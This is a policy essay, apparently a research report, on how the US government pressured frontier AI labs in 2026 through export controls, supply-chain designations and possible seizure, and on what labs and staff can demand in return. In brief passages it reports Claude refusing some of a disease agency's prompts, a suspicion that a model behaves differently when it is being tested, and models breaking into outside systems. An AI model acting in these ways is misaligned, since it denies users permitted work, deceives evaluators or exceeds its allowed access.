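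Commerce lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, through a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Bove reports that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, after 18 days, Commerce withdrew the controls altogether, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

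Some of what each side gave is known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company promised to let officials test important new models and their safeguards before release, to lend staff to the testers, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It also promised research teams and significant computing power for joint work with the government, and help writing a voluntary industry standard.

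In return, the government lifted the license requirement. CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement with Commerce, while *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce acted after reviewing its security concerns. As far as is known, the government did not promise to give notice or meet a standard of evidence before any future order. It is also unclear how much of what Anthropic offered was new, because the company had already been giving officials models to test for nearly two years.

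So the episode produced safety commitments, but it was the company that made them to the government. The government had leverage because it could harm the company. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it had just filed for a public offering. Bove notes that an open quarrel with the administration, or the risk of another shutdown, could hinder the offering.

The order did not give the government a copy of the model or the ability to repair it. Officials had to rely on Anthropic's engineers to build the classifier. The government also let agencies and large companies have Mythos 5 back before settling the rest, presumably because they wanted to use it. Switching off a model that federal agencies rely on harms the government too, and the harm will grow as they rely on it more.

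The order's legal basis is open to challenge. Commerce has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An essay for the Harvard Law Review questions whether using a model through a website amounts to a release of the model. The user receives outputs, but the letter named the models and did not specify which outputs were controlled. Commerce might have had a stronger legal case if it had put the models on its list of controlled items. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of the controls told a House committee that the order had no interagency review and needed none.

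The dispute ended in negotiation, so no court settled these questions. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies, so a lab could mainly bring constitutional claims or argue that officials exceeded their powers. A lab that sued might win after a year or two, but in the meantime its competitors would serve its customers.

Regular licensing would be harder to defend than a single emergency letter. No statute gives an agency general authority to license AI models, and a second analysis in Just Security argues that courts would promptly stop a permit system without that authority. But a company may never challenge such a system in court. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* contends that the unpublished framework completed in August is "voluntary" in name only.

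### Seizure, compensation and secrecy

The main limit on outright seizure comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, with a strike hours away and American troops fighting in Korea, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president could not do this without authority from Congress. Two statutes allowed seizures at the time, but the administration had not met their conditions. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is weakest when it goes against the will of Congress, which in 1947 had rejected seizure as a remedy for strikes. A lab fighting a takeover today could similarly argue that seizure goes against the will of Congress, because Congress dropped the requisition power in 1953.

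One of the two seizure statutes survives in the selective service law. It lets the president take possession of a manufacturer's plant if the manufacturer refuses an order for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. A court would have to decide whether a data center is a plant and a model is an article. *Youngstown* also doesn't stop Congress from passing a new seizure law, and Congress can move quickly after a shock, as it did when it authorized military force within days of the September 2001 attacks.

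The government must still pay for a lawful seizure. Eminent domain is its power to take private property for public use, and the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, which courts usually set at market value. Anthropic alone could cost about as much as the United States spends on defense in a year. Ackerman's proposal to pay the owners next to nothing would conflict with this rule. The rule also covers intangible property such as trade secrets, which the Supreme Court recognized as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The cost would probably frighten legislators more than it would delay officials, because the government can often take property first and argue about the price afterwards. It could also rent a company for a few years instead of buying it.

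Patents give a lab very little protection against the government. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the government and its contractors may use any patented invention without permission. The owner can sue for reasonable compensation but cannot get an injunction, so the government can start using the invention immediately. The threat of using this power can also change a negotiation. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and the company cut its price to the government from $1.77 to 95 cents a pill. But labs keep their most valuable methods as trade secrets, which section 1498 does not cover, and the section does not require patent owners to explain how to make their inventions work.

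The government can also stop people from publishing. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret for a year, and they can renew the order. A lab can avoid this by not applying for a patent. Classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, which includes work under a classified contract but normally not research that a lab funded itself. Atomic energy law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. A ban on publishing private research would also face a First Amendment challenge, in which the government would probably have to show an imminent threat to national security.

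Secrecy powers matter mainly because they make it harder for others to use their leverage. A lab under a secrecy rule cannot tell Congress or the public exactly what it is refusing to do, or why.

### Compelling people

None of these powers lets the government force a researcher to work. The Defense Production Act expressly excludes employment contracts from the contracts the government can enforce under it. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) the Supreme Court used it to strike down a state law that in effect made quitting a job a crime. Courts also generally refuse to order anyone to perform a contract for personal services.

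Conscription is the large exception. The Supreme Court upheld the draft in 1918 and dismissed the argument that it was involuntary servitude. The power to induct people expired in 1973, and Congress would have to restore it. Congress might authorize a draft of people with particular skills, since the Selective Service System already keeps a standby plan for doctors and nurses. A draft of AI researchers would miss many of them, because the law exempts foreigners on temporary visas.

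The Army conscripted technical workers for the atomic bomb project. Physicist Richard Feynman supervised a group of them at Los Alamos, young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. He recalled that they solved three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after he got permission to tell them what they were working on. This is one man's recollection, and better methods account for some of the gain, but the soldiers were under orders in both periods.

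Without drafting people, officials can make it harder for them to leave or to work elsewhere. During the Second World War, the War Manpower Commission told employers in many areas not to hire workers from essential industries without a release from their previous job. It limited workers' options mostly by restricting employers rather than the workers themselves. A modern version could attach hiring limits to federal contracts or tie a foreign researcher's visa more closely to the project.

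Requiring security clearances would by itself reduce what a researcher can ask for, because it would worsen her options if she leaves the project. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a review board could not re-examine the reasons for denying a clearance, and courts have deferred to agencies on such decisions since. Officials could therefore shut a troublesome researcher out of the only frontier work in the country with little risk of being overruled. People who have held clearances also have to submit some of their later writing for review. But taking away a researcher's clearance would also deprive the project of her work.

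### What stays behind after a seizure

A government with a valid order and the means to enforce it could take a lab's buildings, chips, source code and the weights of a finished model. These are worth a great deal, though a seized model would soon fall behind newer ones.

A lab's tacit knowledge is harder to take than its files. This is skill that people have but have not written down, such as how to recognize early that a training run is going wrong, or which plausible ideas the team has already tried and dropped. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) studied British laboratories that wanted to copy a new kind of laser and found none that had succeeded from published articles alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. A government that seized a lab's files would be better placed than those laboratories, since internal notes and code are much fuller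 than a journal article, but it would probably still need some of the people who wrote them.

Effort is difficult to compel because supervisors can't easily tell whether work is slow because the problem is hard or because the worker isn't trying. It is sometimes possible, though. Stalin's government imprisoned the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, and he and his fellow prisoners designed a successful bomber in custody. But they worked under threats that American law forbids, and their supervisors could measure the bomber's performance in flight.

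The largest loss for safety may be candor about risks. An inspector can demand every document, but the most useful warning may be an engineer's unwritten suspicion that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. People who resent a takeover, or fear losing their clearance, have good reason to keep such suspicions to themselves. A government will see this as a loss only if it already cares about the danger, so officials who think the risks are exaggerated will undervalue willing help and be readier to use force.

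A state can take control of an industry and still depend on the people who ran it, as the United States did with its railroads in the First World War. In December 1917, with loaded freight cars jamming the eastern ports, President Wilson used a 1916 statute to take over the railroads on two days' notice and put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge. McAdoo had no staff who could run a national rail network, so he divided the country into three regions and assigned them to the presidents of the New York Central, the Illinois Central and the Chicago and North Western. A few months later he removed company presidents from control of their own lines, because he doubted that they could serve both the government and their companies. He replaced them with federal managers, most of them experienced railroad officers.

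The congestion had eased by spring. The government contributed the authority, which the companies lacked, to pool cars and terminals and to send freight by the shortest route regardless of who owned the track. It paid the owners a rent equal to their average earnings over the previous three years, roughly $900 million a year, and had lost more than a billion dollars by the time it returned the lines in 1920. It had to concede fairly little to get the managers' cooperation, since their companies had a guaranteed income and the country was at war.

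Nobody tested how the trains would have run without their managers, but the case of the retailer Montgomery Ward gives some idea of what happens when managers refuse to cooperate. In April 1944, soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office after he defied a government labor order. The Army took over many of the company's stores and warehouses that December, but its executives still would not cooperate, and officers struggled to carry out the wage rulings that had prompted the seizure. A frontier lab would probably be harder to run than the railroads or Montgomery Ward, because so much of what the government wants is knowledge held by perhaps a few hundred people, though that could change if AI systems take over enough of the research.

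### China's greater powers

The Chinese government has many more ways to make a company obey. The Cairo Review lists several, including cybersecurity reviews, data rules, compulsory registration of models, state purchasing, allocation of computing power and informal guidance through Communist Party channels. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The government can also influence a firm's decisions from inside with a very small investment. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of three directors.

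With these tools available, officials have little reason to seize a lab. The Cairo Review calls their approach "state steering" and expects that even in a crisis they would start with tighter licensing, mandatory government access and direct instructions. They would formally take over a company only if those measures failed and the company was both essential and unmanageable. This might happen, for example, if a leading lab resisted orders on military uses or during a confrontation over Taiwan.

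Official policy in China suggests that consent has value there, although the running example implies it should have almost none. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy, and planning documents promise better pay for technical staff, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and more access to computing. A government that could get the same results by command would not need to offer these things. The Cairo Review takes them as a sign that Beijing knows it cannot run frontier AI by orders alone, because the labs depend on a limited number of elite engineers and on the freedom to experiment.

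Chinese engineers have obtained money, mobility and computing in return for their cooperation, all of which officials can grant without giving up any control over what the labs build. A binding review or a duty to pause, however, would limit the state itself, and an engineer who publicly refused to work without one would take a much greater personal risk than a colleague in California.

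## What AI companies can demand

American companies have won large concessions from a government that needed them, at least when they asked for money. In May 1940, as German armies overran France, President Roosevelt called for enough factories to build 50,000 military aircraft a year. The government had almost no aircraft factories of its own, and private manufacturers were slow to sign contracts.

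The manufacturers objected to two rules. The first was a cap on profits, which a 1934 law had imposed on Navy planes. Congress later extended the cap to Army planes and, in June 1940, lowered it to 8%. The second was a tax rule that made companies spread the cost of a new factory over its useful life, which could be 20 years, although the orders that justified building it might stop after two or three. The manufacturers remembered that the government had canceled most of its aircraft orders soon after the 1918 armistice. By early August 1940, the Army had reportedly signed contracts for only 33 of the roughly 4,000 planes that Congress had funded.

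The government gave way on both rules. The Second Revenue Act, which Roosevelt signed on 8 October 1940, suspended the profit cap and let companies write off an approved defense plant over five years, or less if the emergency ended sooner. It also taxed excess profits at 25% to 50%. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had written in his diary that a capitalist country preparing for war has to let business make money from it, "or business won't work."

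The manufacturers had leverage because nobody else could build the planes in time. The same rules gave each of them the same reason to wait, so they didn't need to organize a joint refusal. On 16 September, Congress authorized the president to take over plants that refused defense orders, but three weeks later it still passed the concessions.

The companies kept only part of what they had won. In April 1942, Congress let officials renegotiate contracts to recover excessive profits, and later that year it raised the excess profits tax to 90%. The five-year write-off lasted through the war, probably in part because a company with a certificate could claim it on its tax return without further approval.

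None of these concessions concerned safety. A tax write-off cost the Treasury money but left the War Department free to decide which planes to buy and where to send them. A binding review or a pause rule would limit that kind of freedom, so a government in a hurry might refuse either one even if it were willing to pay the company more.

### What a lab can withhold

The most valuable thing a lab can withhold is its next model. Judge Rita Lin explained why in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Once Anthropic's model Claude is on a military network, it doesn't change, and the company can't update it like ordinary software. Any improvement has to come as a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

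A lab can also withhold its engineers' help. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. Without that help, the agency would have had to accept the refusals or switch models.

Security knowledge is harder to bargain with. Before Anthropic let outsiders use its Mythos model in April 2026, it briefed senior officials at several agencies. It also put substantial resources into securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. In theory, it could have asked for a safety condition before doing either. But a company that kept quiet about a serious vulnerability would put the public at risk, and officials would probably not believe its managers were willing to do that.

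Finally, a lab can refuse to help the government move to another supplier. President Trump seems to have worried about this. When he ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the changeover. But Amodei had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it preferred one. An abrupt exit might have endangered troops, and it would have supported the charge that Anthropic was unreliable. The offer was responsible, but it made it easier for the Pentagon to reject the company's terms.

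A lab can't withhold a model that it has already delivered. According to the evidence before Lin, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude on the Pentagon's systems, or see what users ask it. This greatly weakened the company's position in the dispute.

### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude was the only AI model authorized in classified settings until early 2026. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human deciding to. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance while these limits were in force.

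Anthropic already had its two conditions, but the Pentagon wanted to reopen the bargain. In the fall of 2025, they discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial AI models to some 3 million military and civilian staff and contractors. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This renegotiation began only a few months after the July agreement, much sooner than the average for the concessions in Guasch's study.

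Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On surveillance, it argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. This is a disagreement over what the law should allow. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. This is a manufacturer's judgment of its own product, and better test results could change it.

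Even if Anthropic had won, the promise would have been weak, because the limits existed only in the contract and the Pentagon could have broken them without Anthropic finding out. A right to send in an auditor would have made the limits much stronger, though the military would probably have fought that even harder.

In January 2026, Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, and Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon knew it depended on Claude. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an official who conceded that the military would struggle to replace it quickly, because other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

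On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei in person that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Lin later pointed out that the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would have treated it as a threat.

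Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation soon afterwards. The United States attacked Iran that weekend, and two sources told CBS News that American forces had used Claude in the attack (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*).

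The two sides still kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here," but the two sides never reached a deal. Lin thought it plausible that officials would have made one quietly after punishing the company in public. That suggests the public quarrel hurt the talks more than the two limits did, although officials might have had less reason to negotiate without public attention.

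### The designations and the courts

A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier's products from specified government work. Hegseth made two designations, the first under section 3252 of title 10, a 2010 law covering the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. He made the second under section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that these are separate powers, and it had to challenge the designations in separate courts.

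Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Defense firms reacted within days. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites an investor with ten portfolio companies that had pulled back from using Claude for defense and were replacing it. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its defense-related revenue by at least half and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, so the punishment for refusing would have cost Anthropic many times more than losing the contract.

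Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what section 3252 allows. The government based its whole case on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. Officials first claimed that Anthropic might switch off Claude during an operation. When it became clear that Anthropic couldn't do this, they argued that it might tamper with a future version.

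The ruling was a clear victory for Anthropic but gave it little leverage. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose any AI vendor. Her ruling protects a company that refuses and publicly explains why, and it limits the consequences of refusing, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept the company's terms.

Under the 2018 law, Anthropic's other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April, the judges refused to suspend that designation during the lawsuit. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

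On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by 2 votes to 1. The majority found it reasonable to designate Anthropic after the company refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

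This need not contradict the evidence that Anthropic cannot shut Claude down, since a model's training can lead it to refuse an instruction, as Claude did at the disease control agency, without anyone at the company intervening. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao dwelt on how unpredictable such models are. But the models replacing Claude are unpredictable too. The government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

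Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a company that openly and honestly holds the government to agreed limits is not what the law means by a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems closer to the purpose of such laws, because a saboteur hides what it is doing, while Anthropic put its limits in a contract and argued about them for months. If the majority's reading stands, any defense supplier that openly asks for a safety condition will have to consider whether the Pentagon might blacklist it for asking.

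For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In November, the case was still open and had not been settled.

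### Seven months to replace Claude

The dispute is the best evidence so far of how long a government needs to replace a frontier model. The Pentagon planned on about six months and appears to have needed about seven.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the break | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump orders agencies to stop using Claude |
| 5 March | 6 | The Pentagon tells its units to remove Claude within 180 days |
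| 27 August | 181 | Trump's six-month phase-out period ends |
| 31 August | 185 | ChatGPT and Grok join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael says that about 90% of the work has moved |
| 30 September | 215 | Michael's target for finishing |

The last two dates come from *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael also said that Maven, the Palantir system the military uses for intelligence and targeting, had switched "months ago." Some users had moved sooner. On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the Marines would not be using Claude in Maven.

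Michael has an obvious reason to make the change sound easy. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. That official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, which doesn't let users build agents or connect the models to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the replacement models.

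The Pentagon had also begun lining up other suppliers before the break. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini had been on GenAI.mil since December 2025 and that officials had always planned to add ChatGPT and Grok. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A government that started looking for a supplier only after a company refused would need longer.

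If the replacement time in the earlier example were seven months instead of twelve, a lab could obtain the pause rule only until month 3, and never the binding board. Even this overstates the lab's leverage, because the example assumes that the government goes without the lab's help while it looks for a substitute. During a war, the Pentagon kept using the Claude models it already had, so it lost very little with each month of searching.

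A lab could avoid this by keeping its model on its own servers or supplying it under a license that expires. The government would then lose the model on the day the talks failed, which would give the lab far more leverage. But the lab would also look much more like the supplier that the D.C. Circuit's majority feared, one whose model might stop working during an operation. A military customer will probably insist on its own copy for this reason.

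Officials also learned from the dispute with Anthropic. Michael said it was a mistake to have relied on a single model, regardless of who was right. Several labs' models already run on classified networks, so the Pentagon could replace the next lab that refuses much faster than it replaced Anthropic.

Anthropic regained some influence by building a better model. It announced its plan to use Mythos for cyberdefense on 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump said that the government would never do business with the company again. Ten days later, Amodei was at the White House to discuss how the company and the government might work together on it. News reports cited in Lin's order indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model. But Anthropic does not seem to have asked for any safety condition in return, and in June the Commerce Department showed with its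 export order how easily it could hurt the company.

### What the rivals accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Yet IBTimes UK's *US Military Used Anthropic AI to Crunch Intel and Pick Targets* reports that OpenAI's contract includes safety rules against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon gave a competitor terms very close to those it had just refused Anthropic.

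The most likely explanation is that the two sets of limits look alike but work differently. Anthropic wanted to prohibit certain uses even when they were legal. Hegseth's January memo required every AI contract to allow any lawful use, so OpenAI's rules may do little more than restate existing legal prohibitions and leave the Pentagon to decide what is lawful. OpenAI had also agreed to some kind of "safety layer." Amodei called it "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. Google and xAI presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause too, but less is known about what else they agreed to.

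Anthropic's refusal didn't improve its own terms, but it may have helped OpenAI improve its terms. Officials had just lost their main supplier over two issues, on the eve of a war, so they had reason to accept some wording about both. OpenAI also had reason to ask for it, since some of its own staff sided with Anthropic. However, there is no public evidence that the military uses any model differently as a result.

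### The White House Accord

The companies had another chance to make demands on 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Trump invited their leaders to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, a short statement on safety. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Amazon and Microsoft, which run much of the cloud computing that AI depends on, did not.

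The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking into other systems.
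2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

These are sensible measures, and the outside auditor goes beyond what many companies had done before. But the Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Its reported terms include no penalty for falling short and no deadline for compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this reference vague. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented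 it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

The Accord imposes duties only on companies. The government did not promise to audit its own use of AI, to give notice before it restricts a model, or to apply the four layers to models it trains or controls. The Accord therefore contains no safety conditions in the sense used here.

The companies could probably have asked for more. Trump wanted their signatures after a summer of alarming incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached or broke into outside systems. One extra sentence could have extended the four layers to any frontier project under government control. Since no such project existed, officials would have given up almost nothing that day by agreeing, and people could have cited the sentence later.

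Most of the companies may have had little interest in asking for limits on the government. An accord that lets them police themselves is worth a lot to firms that would otherwise face regulation. Companies bargain for what their owners and managers want, and such limits are seldom their top priority. This is a serious weakness in relying on companies, and it would remain even if they had much more leverage.

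### Undercutting and antitrust law

OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon showed how easily a rival can weaken a lab's refusal. The aircraft makers of 1940 all wanted the same concessions, but AI labs differ in how much they worry about safety, and the least worried lab can usually offer the government better terms.

Labs could bargain for safety conditions by jointly refusing to cooperate without them, but antitrust law is an obstacle. In September 1983, about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington's criminal courts stopped taking new cases until the city paid them more. The city gave in after about two weeks. The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the lawyers, and in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that their boycott was illegal price fixing, even though city officials had sympathized with them.

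Those lawyers wanted higher pay for themselves, whereas labs that refused to work without an independent safety board could argue that their boycott was political, which the First Amendment sometimes protects. They might win, but Ferguson, one of the Super Intelligence Force's leaders, now chairs the agency that sued the lawyers. The Defense Production Act can shield some agreements between competitors, but only those the government sponsors.

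Labs have safer ways to act in parallel. Antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together for a new law, including one creating a board with power over a government project. Each lab can also independently publish the terms on which it will work for a state, and others can copy them without any agreement. The signatories of the Accord have promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards. If those meetings produced a standard for outside audits, a lab could ask the government to meet the standard already asked of the companies. A lab could still abandon the shared position, but these steps would make doing so more embarrassing.

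### The risk of provoking a takeover

A refusal might also push officials into the takeover that the company hoped to influence. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that officials consider compelling suppliers who refuse. The government could then end up with full control, no safety conditions, and none of the company's most cautious managers.

In the end, though, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic instead of taking control of it. It could do this because it had a working copy of Claude and other suppliers available. Officials have much more reason to seize a lab they can't replace, so a lab far ahead of its competitors could demand the most but would also face the greatest risk of seizure.

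The aircraft makers were in that position in 1940, and the government chose to pay them even after Congress had authorized it to take over their plants. It needed their managers and engineers to expand production, and it would have gained little by seizing factories that did not yet exist. A lab has some protection if the government likewise needs its staff to build its next model. It can reduce the risk further by asking for a condition that officials can accept without losing face, such as an outside audit, and by offering something that the government would lose in a takeover.

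The objection also has less force for anyone who expects a takeover whatever the companies do.

### Terms for an elected government

Hegseth's main complaint was that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He said that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives." A Pentagon statement quoted by Fortune (2026) said the dispute was about the principle that the military must be able to use technology for all lawful purposes. Hegseth's argument about who should decide is strong, because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic, and an executive with worse judgment than Amodei could use the same leverage for much worse ends.

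Declining to sell something is different from controlling the buyer. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it change suppliers. A company may also know things about its product that the buyer doesn't. An aircraft maker wouldn't be usurping the air force's authority if it warned that a wing would fail above a certain speed. Anthropic's case against using Claude in autonomous weapons was largely a warning of this kind. Its case against surveillance is harder to defend on these grounds, because the company has no special authority to decide how far a government may watch its citizens.

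The distinction between refusing and controlling also weakens as a company becomes harder to replace, so companies have the weakest claim to set terms when they have the most power to do so. Anthropic's refusal is an ordinary business decision when the Pentagon can turn to three other labs, but if only one lab could build a model that the country's defense depended on, its refusal would in practice be a veto.

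A company has a better answer to Hegseth if it asks for decisions to be made by someone accountable to the public, such as a board that Congress creates and can later change or abolish. The company would then be using its leverage to check the government without keeping that power for itself. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies. But if Michael's account is accurate, the proposal would have put a private company in the middle of urgent military decisions, and officials understandably objected.

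## What researchers and engineers can demand

If a company gives in to the government, its staff can still refuse to work. Officials can threaten a lab's revenue, and with a new law they could take its chips and model weights. But short of a draft, nobody can order the people who train those models to stay.

Staff have less to fear from the government than their employer, whose chief executive has to think about investors, export licenses and the next contract. An engineer with savings and a good reputation can find other work, and officials have no easy way to punish a thousand people who have only resigned. Employees can also generally bargain together, whereas rival companies that did so would risk an antitrust case. If the government merged the labs, much of the companies' leverage would pass to their employees.

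### When a threat to leave works

Managers can ignore most threats to resign. Alexander Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent early 2026 trying to stop Google from signing a military contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) guessed that the company would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might care about losing ten people it could hardly replace. The job market supports his guess. In 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license a startup's technology in a deal that brought back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Fortune (2026) reported in June that he was leaving again.

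People who threaten to leave also need somewhere to go. In August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike over pay and hours. They had a clear demand and rare skills, but the federal government was almost the only employer that could use them. President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return, then fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and people who had stayed at work kept most flights going. Rebuilding the workforce took years, and the government accepted that. Staff of a merged AI project would be in much the same position. If they were federal employees, striking would be a crime, as it was for the controllers, although they could still resign.

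The demand has to be specific enough for everyone to tell whether the other side has met it. Turner expected that a plea not to sign a bad deal would produce a bad contract with better wording, so he drafted 25 pages of terms. They required human control over each use of force, had a neutral auditor check compliance with that rule, and banned untargeted profiling with AI. Turner was ready to trade away some of the other provisions. A deadline also matters, because without one managers can wait for people to calm down or to leave one at a time, which a large team can usually absorb.

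Even then, signing a letter takes little effort, and whoever receives it has to guess how many signers would actually leave. Suppose that the government would lose 30 if a project's whole research staff left, as in the running example, and that the staff can capture half of whatever loss officials expect. If officials think one signer in five would leave, and the loss is proportional to the number who leave, they expect to lose 6. The staff can then obtain a condition if the government would lose no more than 3 by accepting it. An internal audit team, at a loss of 2, qualifies, but a duty to pause, at a loss of 5, does not. To obtain the duty to pause, the staff would have to convince officials that at least one in three would leave. Real losses are probably not proportional, since a team can cover for its first few absences and may collapse after fifty, so it is even more important that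 officials expect people to leave together.

### OpenAI, November 2023

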